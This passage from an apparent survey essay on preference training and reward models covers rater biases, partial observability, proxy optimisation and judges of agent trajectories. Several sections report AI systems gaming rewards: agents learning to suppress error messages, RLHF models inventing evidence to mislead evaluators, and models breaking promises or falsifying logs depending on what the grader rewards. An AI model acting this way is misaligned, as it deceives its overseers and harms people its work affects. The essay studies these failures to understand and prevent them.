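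Pairwise comparison offers some protection, because a rater who sees 200 delays beside 20,000 will surely notice the difference. Kahneman thought earlier researchers had missed the effect because they showed the same people both quantities. But the comparison only helps when two plans cause the same kind of harm in different amounts. Here one number counts late blood results and the other counts longer drives, so neither helps the rater judge how large the other is.

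Language models show a related pattern. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) asked nine models to rate how good or bad it would feel to win or lose various sums, one at a time, and fitted a curve in which feeling grows with the amount raised to some power. With a power of 1, ten times the money would have ten times the effect. The fitted powers ranged from 0.01 to 0.37, and even at 0.37, ten times the money has only 2.3 times the effect. Diminishing sensitivity is reasonable for one person's money, since the first thousand dollars matters more than the tenth. It is much harder to justify for the number of people harmed, though the experiment didn't test whether models show the same diminishing sensitivity to that number.

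### Testing preferred plans against results

These are reasons to doubt raters' choices between plans, but they don't show that the preferred plans work worse. Testing that requires carrying out both plans and measuring the results. In *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025) did this with puzzles.

The researchers collected 150 maths problems and 150 trivia questions that took several steps to answer. For each question, a language model wrote two different plans, usually of two or three steps, that explained how to find the answer without giving it away. The researchers put the 600 plans into a website called Planorama, which 126 people used.

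Most users first saw both plans for a question and picked the one they thought would help them answer more accurately and quickly, or called a tie. The website then gave them one of the two plans at random, regardless of which they had picked. They had three minutes to answer by following it step by step with a calculator or a search tool. The researchers collected 5,584 comparisons and 4,388 attempts to carry out a plan.

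Nobody could test both plans for the same question, because they would already know the answer the second time. Different people therefore followed each plan, and a plan could look good simply because skilled people happened to get it. To correct for this, the researchers used item response theory, a method that test designers use to separate the difficulty of a question from the ability of the people who answer it:

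P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−γ(θ − β)))

Here θ is the user's skill, β is the difficulty of the question with that plan, and γ is how sharply success depends on skill. The curve is the same as in the Bradley-Terry model, except that it compares a user's skill with a question's difficulty instead of comparing two options. The researchers also included the time users took when they answered correctly. Both plans addressed the same question, so the one with the lower β was more helpful.

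The plan that most users preferred was the more helpful one in 52.0% of maths problems and 55.7% of trivia questions, counting each tie as half. A coin would get 50%. The researchers tried several other ways of predicting which plan would help people more:

| Which plan helped users more, according to | Maths | Trivia |
|---|---|---|
| Users' majority preference | 52.0% | 55.7% |
| GPT-4o acting as rater | 58.7% | 56.3% |
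| Six reward models | 51.3–60.0% | 50.7–53.3% |
| Results of a GPT-4o agent following both plans | 57.3% | 62.7% |

In trivia, the reward models matched users' preferences more closely than users' results, agreeing with the preferences on 60–66% of questions. They also agreed with each other on 73–91% of questions in the two domains, so asking several of them would give much less independent evidence than it seems to. They were even worse at predicting which plan would help the GPT-4o agent, with only 35–43% correct, which is less accurate than choosing at random.

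Simple features of the text explained part of what people and models preferred. Users favoured plans with fewer steps, and in trivia they also favoured plans that repeated more of the question's words. These and three similar features explained 12–14% of the variation in users' preferences, but only about 5% of the variation in helpfulness for trivia and none for maths. Plans with fewer steps did help people with trivia. The AI raters preferred trivia plans with more steps, although the GPT-4o agent did worse with them. This may partly explain why the reward models misjudged what would help the agent.

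One trivia question was which country invented the sport played by the Auckland Aces, a cricket team. Users preferred a plan to look up the answer in a single search. When one user tried it, the search tool returned an irrelevant page called "Super Smash". The other plan split the task into two smaller searches, and everyone who followed it got the right answer. Users couldn't have spotted the problem by reading the first plan, because it depended on how the search tool would respond.

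Balepur and colleagues also examined 100 failed attempts by users and the agent with unhelpful plans. In most of them, the user or agent failed by carrying out a correct step badly. To predict these failures, a rater would have to check whether each step is right and also imagine how someone else will get it wrong.

### How much of the result is noise?

Measurement error could partly explain why agreement was as low as 52% or 56%. The combined agreement across all 300 questions was 53.8%, with a margin of error of nearly six points, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 59%.

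The more important problem is that the measure of helpfulness is itself noisy, because only seven to nine people followed each plan on average. Suppose one plan gives people an 80% chance of success and the other gives them 70%. If eight people try each, the better plan will come out ahead only about 68% of the time (splitting ties evenly). In the remaining third or so of cases, a rater who chose the better plan will appear to be wrong.

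If the raters' errors and the measurement errors are independent, then

agreement = a × m + (1 − a) × (1 − m)

where a is how often the raters are right and m is how often the measure is right. With m at 68%, perfect raters would agree with the measure 68% of the time, which is well above 59%. We can therefore rule out perfect raters. But the observed agreement of 53.8% would correspond to raters who are right 61% of the time, and the margin of error would allow anything from a little under half to about three-quarters. If the plans typically differed by 30 points instead of ten, the measure would be right 93% of the time and the raters only about 54%.

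With a difference of only five points, even perfect raters would agree with the measure about 59% of the time, so it would be hard to distinguish good raters from bad ones in the experiment. The actual calculation is somewhat more favourable to the measure, because it also uses people's speed and adjusts for their skill.

Balepur and colleagues report that the better plan in each pair had clearly better results than the worse one, but they used those same results to decide which plan was better. If eight people tried each of two identical plans with a 75% success rate, the observed success rates would differ by about 17 points on average by chance. The researchers also ran their statistical model five times and got the same winners every time. This shows that the calculation was stable, but not that eight people per plan were enough to identify the better one.

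Another of their tests is less sensitive to this noise, because it averages over hundreds of attempts and doesn't require anyone to know which plan in a given pair was better. The website assigned plans at random, so some users followed the plan they had picked and others followed the one they had rejected. Comparing the two groups showed that users were rarely any more accurate or faster with the plan they had picked. This result also makes it unlikely that people were choosing plans that suited them personally but not others.

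Either people could not tell which plan would help them, or the plans were so similar that the choice hardly mattered. The data can't fully separate these explanations, and both may be true. If the differences were small, the mistakes did these users little harm, and we can learn less from the experiment about pairs in which one plan is much better.

### From puzzles to open-ended plans

The puzzles should have been easy to judge in several respects. The plans had about three steps, the goal was clear, and the users were choosing for themselves, with $50 prizes for the most accurate and fastest. The hospital rater has to judge a much longer plan on behalf of other people, with no single measure of success. If people can't foresee how well a three-step plan will work for them over the next three minutes, there is little reason to trust their forecast of a hospital reorganisation's effects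 on patients over three years.

However, the researchers had chosen plans that mostly led to the right answer, so raters had few bad plans to spot. A hospital administrator would probably notice a plan that leaves an emergency department without blood tests. Real decision-makers can also consult others and ask for more information. Planorama is good evidence that people can misjudge how well a plan will work from reading it, but 52% and 56% are not estimates of how often they would choose the better hospital plan.

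Asking raters which plan will help them, instead of which they like, probably wouldn't solve the problem. Planorama's users were already making that prediction. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026), 178 people ranked pieces of advice twice, once by immediate preference and once by how much they expected it to help in the longer term. The two rankings were nearly the same. For example, answers from an ordinary chatbot beat the alternatives 65% of the time on the first question and 67% on the second. The preferred advice may have been better in the long run, or people may have used their first impression to answer both questions. We can't tell which from the rankings, because they record only what people expected.

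Raters may also miss large differences between open-ended answers. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) compared emotional-support answers that a chatbot wrote in its default style, as a friend, or as a therapist. The answers differed widely in how often they endorsed the user's view or offered a new way to see the situation, yet lay raters gave all three styles nearly the same average helpfulness score, between 2.73 and 2.87.

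### Clinicians' preferences and the safety of answers

Experts might do better. In *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) studied 26,804 comparisons that more than 700 clinicians made between 13 language models' answers to medical questions. The clinicians also scored the answers from −2 to +2 on several criteria, including accuracy and harmlessness. A negative score meant a clinically important failure.

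The researchers conclude that preference is a poor proxy for safety. The most preferred model, GPT-OSS-120B, failed on harmlessness in 18.0% of ratings, while the second most preferred, Gemini 2.5 Flash, failed in 7.2%. But the models didn't all face the same questions, and some received more of the difficult cases, which could explain part of the difference.

The 5,168 comparisons in which the same clinician scored both answers are more informative. The clinician rated the chosen answer as less harmless than the rejected one in 4.0% of them, and as no better in 46.0%. For accuracy, the figures were 2.1% and 39.0%. So in up to nearly half of these comparisons, the label doesn't show which answer the clinician thought was safer.

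Most of these cases were ties, though, and a choice between two equally safe answers is not a concern. When a clinician judged one answer safer than the other, they chose it about 93% of the time. Nobody measured what would have happened to patients, so we don't know whether these judgments were right. A clinician who has just chosen an answer may also score it more generously.

Elhassan and colleagues then tested what best predicted the choices. On a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect), length, clarity and completeness together scored 0.59, slightly better than accuracy and harmlessness at 0.55. All the features together reached only 0.73, so the two groups must overlap a great deal, and the result doesn't prove that clinicians put style before safety. Completeness is also hard to call superficial, because a missing warning could hurt someone. Still, adding length, clarity and completeness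 to the safety scores improved the prediction, so clinicians were responding to something beyond safety.

Accuracy failures rose from 24% on shorter case descriptions to 39% on longer ones, and harmlessness failures rose from 22% to 37%. The models were hardly more cautious on the longer cases, referring the user to emergency or specialist help in 1.4% of answers, up from 1.1%. Longer cases are probably harder in other ways too, so length may not be the cause. But as failures become more common, a rater will more often have to choose between two bad answers, and the label won't show that both were bad.

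The researchers' rankings of the models by preference and by accuracy had a correlation of 0.62 for shorter answers and 0.01 for longer ones. Neither figure is precise, because there were only about a dozen models. If the pattern is real, preferences are least reliable for the long answers that most resemble a plan.

### Why more labels don't remove a shared bias

When 55% of raters favour the better of two plans, about 300 votes are enough for the majority to pick it reliably. If a shared bias leads 55% to favour the worse plan instead, the majority will be wrong 95% of the time, while a single label would be wrong 55% of the time. The votes alone don't show whether raters share such a bias.

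Training on many different plans can make this worse. Noise varies between comparisons, so a reward model learns little from it. A shared preference for short plans or familiar wording recurs across comparisons, so it is easy to learn. It may be easier to learn than the value of the plans' real effects, which differ from plan to plan and are hard to recognise in the text. A reward model that has learned such a preference will apply it to plans that no rater has seen.

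Some researchers hope that better statistical models of raters will solve this. A reward model can learn, for example, that one rater is careless and another is strict, and weight their votes differently. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that such methods are least suited to errors that mostly go in the same direction. If nearly everyone underestimates a harm spread over 20,000 people, no group of raters will stand out as biased, and the votes will look the same as they would if the harm really were that small.

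To detect the error, developers need information that doesn't come from the votes. The clinicians' separate safety scores are one example, though the same people gave them and may have missed the same problems. Planorama's results are better evidence because people followed the plans. Developers could likewise collect feedback after a plan's consequences are known. Planorama's users needed at most three minutes to find out whether a plan worked, but the hospital network would need three years and would see the results of only the plan it had chosen.

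## When consequences lie outside the rater's view

A rater with none of the weaknesses described so far can still pick the worse hospital plan. She may read both plans in full, add up their effects correctly and have no preference for short plans, but she can only weigh the effects she knows about.

Researchers call this partial observability, meaning the rater sees only part of what happened or will happen. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) works out what preference training does under this condition. Its motivating example is software assistants, which do much of their work in the background while the user sees only a summary or a log.

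### Training on believed return

In their theory, each trajectory has a return, which is the total value of everything that happens in it. The rater doesn't see the trajectory itself. She sees an observation, such as a log, and forms a belief about what lies behind it, giving a probability to each trajectory that she thinks could have produced it. She then chooses according to the Bradley-Terry formula, but with the return she expects, V, in place of the true one:

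V(A) = Σ (probability she gives a trajectory after observing A) × (return of that trajectory)

The rater is otherwise ideal, since she knows exactly what each outcome would be worth. Lang and colleagues call this an optimistic assumption and expect problems in practice to be at least as bad.

Developers who fit an ordinary reward model to a rater's choices assume that she saw everything that happened. If the same events always produce the same observation, then with unlimited comparisons the reward model recovers V, the return she believes was achieved, up to a constant. The last stage of training therefore maximises how good the agent's work looks to the rater. Rafailov and colleagues' method, which trains the agent directly on the comparisons, has the same result.

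A rater reading a log has to form beliefs about past events she can't see, while a rater reading a plan has to forecast what will happen. *RLHS* (2025), a paper on simulating consequences before asking for feedback, treats wrong forecasts as a separate problem from the one Lang and colleagues studied, which covers only events during the interaction. But the formula applies to both problems, and in both, an effect that the rater neither sees nor expects doesn't influence her choice.

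### Thirty unseen harms

Suppose Plan A has a visible advantage of 3 over Plan B. Plan A also causes thirty harms that the rater doesn't see or expect, such as a late blood result or a lost laundry contract, and each lowers its value by 0.15. Together they lower it by 4.5, so Plan A is worse overall by 1.5.

| | Raters see only the page | Raters see every effect |
|---|---|---|
| Value of A minus value of B | +3 | −1.5 |
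| Raters choosing A | 95% | 18% |
| Effect of training on the odds of A over B (β = 1) | multiplied by 20 | divided by 4.5 |

When consequences lie outside the raters' view, collecting more labels adds confidence in the result without correcting the error, as with any error that raters share. Nearly all the raters agree, probably feel sure, and would give the same answers a week later. Raters who struggle to add up forty effects, by contrast, disagree with each other, which may alert the developers to the problem.

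Each harm is also only a twentieth of Plan A's visible advantage, so a rater who discovered five of them would still choose Plan A, and she would be right to, given what she knew. She would have to discover 21 of the thirty before Plan B looked better. If there had been one harm of 4.5 instead of thirty small ones, discovering it would have been enough to change her choice.

A general suspicion that plans have hidden harms doesn't help, because it lowers the rater's estimate of both plans equally. She has to suspect Plan A more than Plan B. If she expects centralising plans to have 4.5 more units of hidden harm than other plans, she will choose Plan B 82% of the time. But she will be just as likely to reject a centralising plan that has the same visible advantage and no hidden harms.

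### Hidden errors and needless logs

Lang and colleagues define two failures that can result, both by comparing the trained policy (the agent's way of choosing actions) with the truly best policy. They measure how far the rater overestimates returns and, separately, how far she underestimates them, each averaged over everything the policy does.

- **Deceptive inflation:** the rater overestimates the trained policy by more than she overestimates the best one, and the trained policy looks better to her.
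- **Overjustification:** the rater underestimates the trained policy by less than she underestimates the best one, but the trained policy is really worse.

"Deceptive" here refers to false beliefs that the policy systematically produces in the rater. The definition doesn't require an intention to deceive.

Two examples show how each failure arises. In both, an agent has to install two programs and the rater sees only a log. In the first example, the second installation may fail and print an error, but the agent can use a setting that suppresses error messages. When the log doesn't mention the second program, the rater can't tell whether the agent hid a failure or never attempted the installation. If she usually assumes it made no attempt, she prefers that log to one showing an error, and the agent learns to hide errors.

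In the second example, a successful installation normally produces no message. The agent can turn on detailed logging, which proves that the installation worked but fills pages with output that the rater doesn't want. If she thinks silence means the agent skipped the work, she prefers the long log anyway, and the agent learns to produce it even though a quiet installation would have been better. This failure is called overjustification and results from a rater being too suspicious, whereas deceptive inflation results from her being too trusting. In simulations, the agent's behaviour changed at almost exactly the levels of suspicion that the theory predicted.

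Lang and colleagues prove that at least one of the two failures must occur whenever this kind of training produces a policy that isn't truly best, provided that the best policy doesn't look equally good to the rater. The reason is simple arithmetic:

apparent return = true return + overestimation − underestimation

The trained policy has a higher apparent return than the best policy but a lower true return, so raters must either overestimate it more or underestimate it less than they do the best policy. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, add that the net change in these errors must be at least as large as the loss in true return. In the hospital example, raters overestimate Plan A by 4.5, which is more than its true disadvantage of 1.5.

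An agent that writes plans can inflate them without stating anything false. It can propose savings that move costs from the clinic's budget in the table to patients' travel, which the table omits. It might also overjustify a plan by adding a $2 million consultants' study only to reassure a suspicious rater. Lang and colleagues compare overjustification to a doctoral student who spends an entire weekly meeting describing last week's work in detail. The supervisor is better informed, but they have no time left to discuss what the student should do next.

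### When feedback still reveals the true reward

Developers who know what raters believe can sometimes correct for their mistakes. If Christiano and colleagues had known that raters believed the robot was grasping an object when it only appeared to be, they could have recorded the raters' approval as approval of grasping.

Lang and colleagues give the exact condition under which such a correction works. They represent the rater's beliefs as a matrix B, with a row for each observation and a column for each trajectory. Let G list the true returns of all trajectories, and let G′ be a possible change to them. The rater's choices depend only on B·G, so if B·G′ = 0, she would make the same choices whether the returns were G or G + G′. If zero is the only possible G′ for which B·G′ = 0, her choices determine the true returns up to a constant. Otherwise, several sets of returns fit the data equally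 well, and collecting more labels cannot show which is correct.

The rater's choices and beliefs together determine the true returns in the example with the long log, but not in the example with hidden errors, where a successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent suppressed error messages. There, the choices can be used to infer only an average of the two outcomes' values. A reward function can fit the choices perfectly while greatly overvaluing success with error messages suppressed, as long as it undervalues ordinary success to compensate.

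The researchers also tested a method of learning rewards that accounted for the simulated rater's beliefs. The ordinary method failed in all four test settings, while the belief-aware one found the best policy in three. They attributed one of those successes to luck because the feedback there was ambiguous.

Nobody can write down a rater's probabilities for everything that might happen to a hospital network. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) therefore assumes that people think in terms of a limited number of features. It models the rater's belief as a list of how strongly she thinks each feature is present. The believed return is the sum of these strengths, each weighted by the feature's value to her.

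In one of their examples, a person evaluates computer code. Four features matter: security flaws, syntax errors, simplicity and whether the code is valid. She evaluates four pieces of code, one of which has a security flaw that she misses. She therefore believes the strength of "security flaw" is zero in all four, so the value of that feature drops out of every equation. Her feedback is equally consistent with security flaws being terrible, harmless or desirable.

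Adding one more piece of code, with a flaw she does notice, is enough to determine the value. She still misjudges the earlier piece, but this does no harm if the developers know she missed its flaw.

Both requirements apply to the hospital plans. First, raters must notice a lost laundry contract in at least some comparisons, or its value will remain undetermined. Second, the developers must know in which comparisons the raters noticed it. If raters notice such losses in one plan out of ten but the developers assume they always do, the fitted value will be roughly a tenth of the true one. If the same happened to all thirty harms, the reward model would count them as 0.45 in total instead of 4.5, far too little to outweigh a visible advantage of 3.

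Accounting for what raters missed requires knowing what there was to notice. Lang and Forré suggest that large AI models could supply both the features and the rater's beliefs, and they prove that a model of the rater doesn't have to match her concepts exactly. They present the proposal as preliminary and leave the experiments to others.

### Why resources drain from what the reward leaves out

The danger comes from plans that achieve visible gains by harming people outside the rater's view. Unseen effects would matter less if they were unrelated to the visible ones. Choosing the plan with the best visible effects would then leave the unseen effects no worse on average than choosing at random, and the visible gain would be a real gain.

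Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) studied this with a simple model in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. They describe the world by a list of attributes, and people want more of each. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute also has a lowest possible level. An agent maximises a proxy, an objective that counts only some of the attributes.

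Their first theorem is that if the agent settles on a final state, every omitted attribute will be at its lowest level. If one were any higher, the agent could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise one that the proxy includes. That would increase the proxy, so the state couldn't have been final.

They illustrate the model with a system that recommends online content. The designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The total value is the sum of the four, and limited resources mean that the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The designers put only revenue and engagement into the proxy, partly because community well-being is extremely hard to measure.

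Suppose that no attribute can fall below zero and that the system starts with plenty of diversity and well-being:

| | Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Best balance | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy rises throughout. The total value rises at first, because the system started with too little revenue and engagement, and then falls below where it started. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes the same pattern in language models of various sizes, trained with various methods. As training continues, the proxy score keeps improving while actual quality levels off and eventually gets worse.

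A second theorem gives two conditions under which the loss can become arbitrarily large. The first, called compactness, is that a big enough change in any direction makes the world either impossible or very bad. The second is that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. When both hold, maximising any fixed proxy eventually does severe damage, however the designers choose the attributes and whatever route the agent takes.

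Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, argues that compactness is the wrong condition. It is too weak because it doesn't imply any loss. In Neth's example, people care equally about happiness and beauty, neither of which can fall below zero, and an agent maximises happiness alone. The world ends up with about 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty. If it started with 3 units of each, the total has fallen from 6 to 4.25. But if it started with 2 of each, the total has risen slightly, because beauty could fall by only 2 units. Compactness is also too strong, since it excludes any scale of value on which there is a limit to how bad things can get.

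Neth proposes a condition called Actual Balance. It holds if some attribute omitted from the proxy is above its minimum today, and every possible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than today's. Maximising the proxy then eventually leaves people worse off than doing nothing. The hospital network probably meets this condition, because patients' access to blood tests is well above its minimum and no saving on purchasing would make up for losing it entirely.

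A proxy that includes every attribute can still be dangerous if its weights are wrong. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) describes a restaurant agent that counts the number of meals served and customers' satisfaction. With some weightings, the agent's best option is to sacrifice satisfaction completely and serve as many cheap meals as it can. The researchers prove that such proxies exist, but not that training is likely to produce one. Still, if raters care about as much about 200 late blood results as about 20,000, a reward model trained on their preferences would learn badly wrong weights.

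### Where real plans differ from the model

These theorems describe an agent that optimises its proxy fully. A manager who picks one of two plans is hardly optimising. Training an agent on many thousands of comparisons is much closer to what the theorems describe, although the penalty for drifting from the starting point limits how far the agent optimises. It is hard to know in advance how much optimisation is too much, and the survey reports that quality can begin to fall before training has gone through the data once.

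Limited resources may not force a tradeoff either. If the hospital network pays for two copies of the same software, an agent can save money without taking anything from anyone. Early plans may rely on savings like this, and their good results could encourage managers to trust later plans, when the only savings left require real sacrifices.

Rules also keep many omitted attributes well above their theoretical minimum. Clinical standards limit how late a blood result can be, and employment law limits what the network can do to its night staff. Such rules are good at preventing one large harm but offer less protection against thirty small ones, each of which may be legal.

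The model also assumes that the agent can exchange any attribute for any other, but some attributes rise and fall together. Shorter waiting times please the patients who answer the satisfaction survey and also help those who don't, so rewarding satisfaction among the first group benefits the second. Whether training harms people the rater doesn't see therefore depends on how the visible gains are achieved, which the comparison doesn't record.

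Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that two changes to their model prevent the loss. The first is to hold the omitted attributes constant, which penalties for unrequested changes try to approximate. The second is to have people keep revising the proxy to include the attributes that matter most at the time, and do so before the agent has changed the world very much.

Neth objects that revising the proxy this way requires measuring every attribute, and the designers used a proxy because they couldn't do that. A more modest approach is to stop when things seem to be getting worse overall and then look for a better proxy. This requires only a rough judgment of the overall trend, but the designers have to make it in time. If the harm from a hospital plan shows up in its third year, the agent may have written hundreds of similar plans by then.

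### People outside the conversation

Designers can often add a forgotten attribute later, but the interests of people outside the conversation are harder to add because the usual way of collecting comparisons always excludes them. The hospital's managers write the request, the agent answers it, and a rater judges how well the answer serves the managers. The laundry's workers don't write the request, read the plans or choose between them.

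When the consequences are diffuse, most of the people affected are in this position. Neth suggests thinking of attributes as people bargaining over fixed resources. A proxy is then the best deal for the people who are represented, and the first theorem implies that everyone else gets as little as possible.

Recruiting raters from the general public would help only a little, because the vote of someone who would lose a job counts the same as the vote of someone who would barely notice the difference. Suppose one rater in a thousand works at the laundry and always votes for Plan B. Plan A's share of the vote would fall from 95.3% to 95.2%. If each of the thirty harms had a separate group of victims this large, all voting for Plan B, Plan A would still get 92%.

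Raters can care about other people, and developers can instruct them to. This should help with effects that a thoughtful person would guess, such as layoffs after a merger. But in Lang and colleagues' theory, a rater's concern affects her choice only through what she believes will happen. A rater who would be very sorry to see the laundry close will still choose Plan A if she doesn't know that the laundry depends on the hospital.

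### Evaluators who tried as hard and made more mistakes

In theory, training on approval can widen the gap between how good an agent's work looks and how good it is. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this happens with real people. Its models had about seven billion parameters, which was small even then, so its figures are now mainly of historical interest.

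In one task, a model answered a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem. The researchers knew the correct answers and had a full set of tests for the programs. They recruited 35 experienced readers to judge the answers and ten students with programming experience to judge the programs. The readers had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. The programmers had ten minutes and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements, and neither knew whether an answer came from the model before or after training.

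For the questions, the researchers trained the model against two reward models, one fitted to people's judgements of similar arguments and the other to general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. For the programs, they had too few human judgements to fit a reward model, so they imitated one by rewarding any program that passed the two simplest tests. This reward agreed with the human evaluators almost as well as the evaluators agreed with each other.

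| | Questions, specialised reward | Questions, general reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval after training | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate, before and after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that evaluators accepted, before and after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but the answers became hardly any more correct. With the specialised reward, the evaluators were less accurate than a coin toss. They put no less effort into judging the trained model. The readers used their full three minutes both before and after the model was trained, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds on average, against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them.

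The trained model made its wrong answers more persuasive. It invented more convincing evidence, including statistics, and contradicted itself less. Its programs became harder to read, so evaluators had to rely on the few tests they wrote themselves, which wrong programs often passed. In one case, the trained model's program passed only 27% of the full test suite but every test the evaluator wrote. The original model's program passed 58% of the full test suite but failed the evaluator's first test.

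When the researchers rewarded correctness instead, the model's answers improved and its wrong answers misled people much less often. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, not reinforcement learning in general. The increase in errors under the flawed reward fits the definition of deceptive inflation, because the answers looked better to evaluators and evaluators overestimated them more.

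The evaluators could have found many of these errors with more time, since the passage and the program were in front of them. The researchers didn't test whether longer deadlines or more skilled evaluators would have changed the result. With the hospital plans, more time would help only if the rater used it to find information the plans don't contain.

Later work has looked at what models learn about the grader, the person or program that assigns the reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) compared versions of a model from early and late in its reinforcement learning. The researchers led some copies of each version to believe that the grader rewards honesty, and others that it rewards completing the task even though the organisation's leaders demand honesty. The early version broke an explicit promise in 24% of cases under the first belief and 40% under the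 second. The late version did so in only 9% of cases under the first belief, and the gap between its two rates was much larger. A second test, in which the model could falsify a log, showed the same pattern.

So the late version's honesty depended more on what it believed the grader would reward. Whether this is encouraging or worrying depends on whether graders can recognise dishonesty. The researchers gave the model these beliefs, so the experiment doesn't show how often models form such beliefs about human raters by themselves.

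One response is to let the grader see more. Li and colleagues reduced deceptive behaviour in small models by training them alongside a monitor that reads the whole trajectory and reports signs of deception. Such a monitor could catch an agent that suppresses error messages, because the trajectory includes the command that does so. But the trajectory wouldn't include the laundry losing its contract, because that happens months after the agent hands over the hospital plan and the trajectory ends.

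## How reward models judge long agent trajectories

Reading everything an agent did takes a long time. In *AgentHorizon*, Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026) collected recordings of computer tasks with a median of 121 steps, and a professional took 1.7 hours on average to do a first review of each recording. The language model GPT-5.5 judged a recording for about 40 cents. Developers therefore leave much of this work to models, which researchers call judges when they are used this way.

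### From one answer to a whole trajectory

An agent's trajectory contains tool calls as well as text. A tool call is a structured request to another program, such as a flight search with a date and a destination. The trajectory also includes the program's response. A judge has to check whether the agent picked the right tool, filled in the right values and reported the response accurately.

Showing a judge every step can help a good deal. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, planted faults in correct runs of a simulated support desk. Some faults left the final reply unchanged. A judge that saw only the request and the reply flagged 34–76% of the runs with such faults, depending on the type, but it flagged the fault-free originals just as often because it saw the same text in both cases. When it checked every step, it caught all of these faults and raised no false alarms on 100 clean runs.

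A scalar reward model, the kind used in the basic method, scores each trajectory separately, and the higher score wins. *Automating SKILL.md Generation for Computer-Using Agents via Interaction Trajectory Mining* (2026) describes one for agents' plans, trained to score annotated plans above synthetic near misses. The code cuts off the request and plan at 1,024 tokens (word fragments), perhaps two pages, so nothing after that point can affect the score.

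A generative reward model usually reads both options, writes a critique and names the better one. In *One Model to Critique Them All*, Li, Tu and colleagues (2025) trained a family of these models, called ToolRM. They cut existing conversations just before an assistant's message and had five language models write that message. A simple program compared each attempt with the original. An attempt with the wrong number of tool calls scored zero, and otherwise the score depended on how many of the values in the calls matched. The researchers then paired attempts with different scores and rewarded ToolRM for naming the higher-scoring one. They had first tried training it to score one attempt at a time, but it learned to imitate the typical spread of scores without analysing the attempts.

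This training raised a small model's accuracy from 58% to 72% on the researchers' own benchmark, where Claude 4 Sonnet scored 64%. A scalar model, InternLM2-7B-Reward, scored 71%, but the comparison favours scalar models. Judges that read both options had to choose correctly in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%, compared with 50% for a scalar model.

Developers can also use a general language model as the judge, without special training, by giving it the trajectory and a set of instructions. *ParaAgent* (2026) used such a judge to produce training rewards. The judge agreed with human labels on 89% of verdicts about quality, 83% about faithfulness and 81% about usefulness. The check used 100 reference trajectories, though, and rejecting a bad trajectory that looks good is probably harder than judging these.

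The survey *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) distinguishes judges that read a fixed text from those that gather evidence before deciding. In AgentHorizon, GPT-5.5's accuracy on the harder tasks rose from 69% to 81% when it could open screenshots and search the log itself. The accuracy of Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model, fell from 78% to 70% with the same access. The fixed version also used shrunken screenshots, so the ability to search may not explain all of GPT-5.5's gain.

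### Plan-RewardBench

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Agents via Planning*, tested scalar models, generative reward models and general models on the same trajectories. Their benchmark, Plan-RewardBench, came out in April 2026 and contains 1,171 pairs in four families:

- Complex planning (484 pairs): the agent has to break a request into steps, and the user may change the requirements along the way.
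- Error recovery (361 pairs): a tool fails or returns nothing, and the agent has to work out why.
- Tool irrelevance (275 pairs): no available tool fits the request, so the agent should answer directly or admit that it can't help.
- Safety refusal (51 pairs): the user asks for something harmful, sometimes after many ordinary requests.

About 70% of the trajectories are natural attempts by various language models. The researchers made the rest by spoiling good trajectories. For some, they used fixed rules, such as dropping a budget limit or repeating a failed call. For others, a language model introduced one flaw by rewriting part of what the user sees, leaving the tool calls and responses unchanged. The results are near misses that read about as well as the originals. In most groups, the better and worse trajectories have almost the same average length, so a judge can't succeed just by preferring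 long ones. In the safety refusal group, however, the worse trajectories are nearly twice as long.

The labels also come from three model judges, who scored each trajectory from 1 to 5. The researchers used the median score, discarded cases that were still ambiguous after further review, and kept a pair only if a separate head-to-head comparison confirmed the order.

Two people then independently chose the better trajectory in 291 of the pairs. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), ranged from 0.71 for complex planning to 0.86 for safety refusal. A kappa of 0.71 corresponds to agreement on about 86% of pairs, so people can usually tell which trajectory is better. But these figures don't measure how often the two people agreed with the panel's labels.

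The table shows the results for five of the judges, including the best of each kind. Guessing would give 50% in every column.

| Judge | Kind | Hard multi-turn planning | Error recovery | Tool irrelevance | Safety refusal | Average of all seven groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Plus | General | 68.77% | 73.75% | 63.73% | 55.88% | 69.96% |
| INF-ORM 70B | Scalar | 65.03% | 69.78% | 66.91% | 58.53% | 69.21% |
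| Gemini 3 Flash | General | 47.53% | 67.31% | 75.55% | 78.43% | 69.07% |
| GPT-5 | General | 45.82% | 69.39% | 69.73% | 84.80% | 68.54% |
| RRM-32B | Generative | 62.10% | 67.15% | 61.15% | 60.30% | 66.45% |

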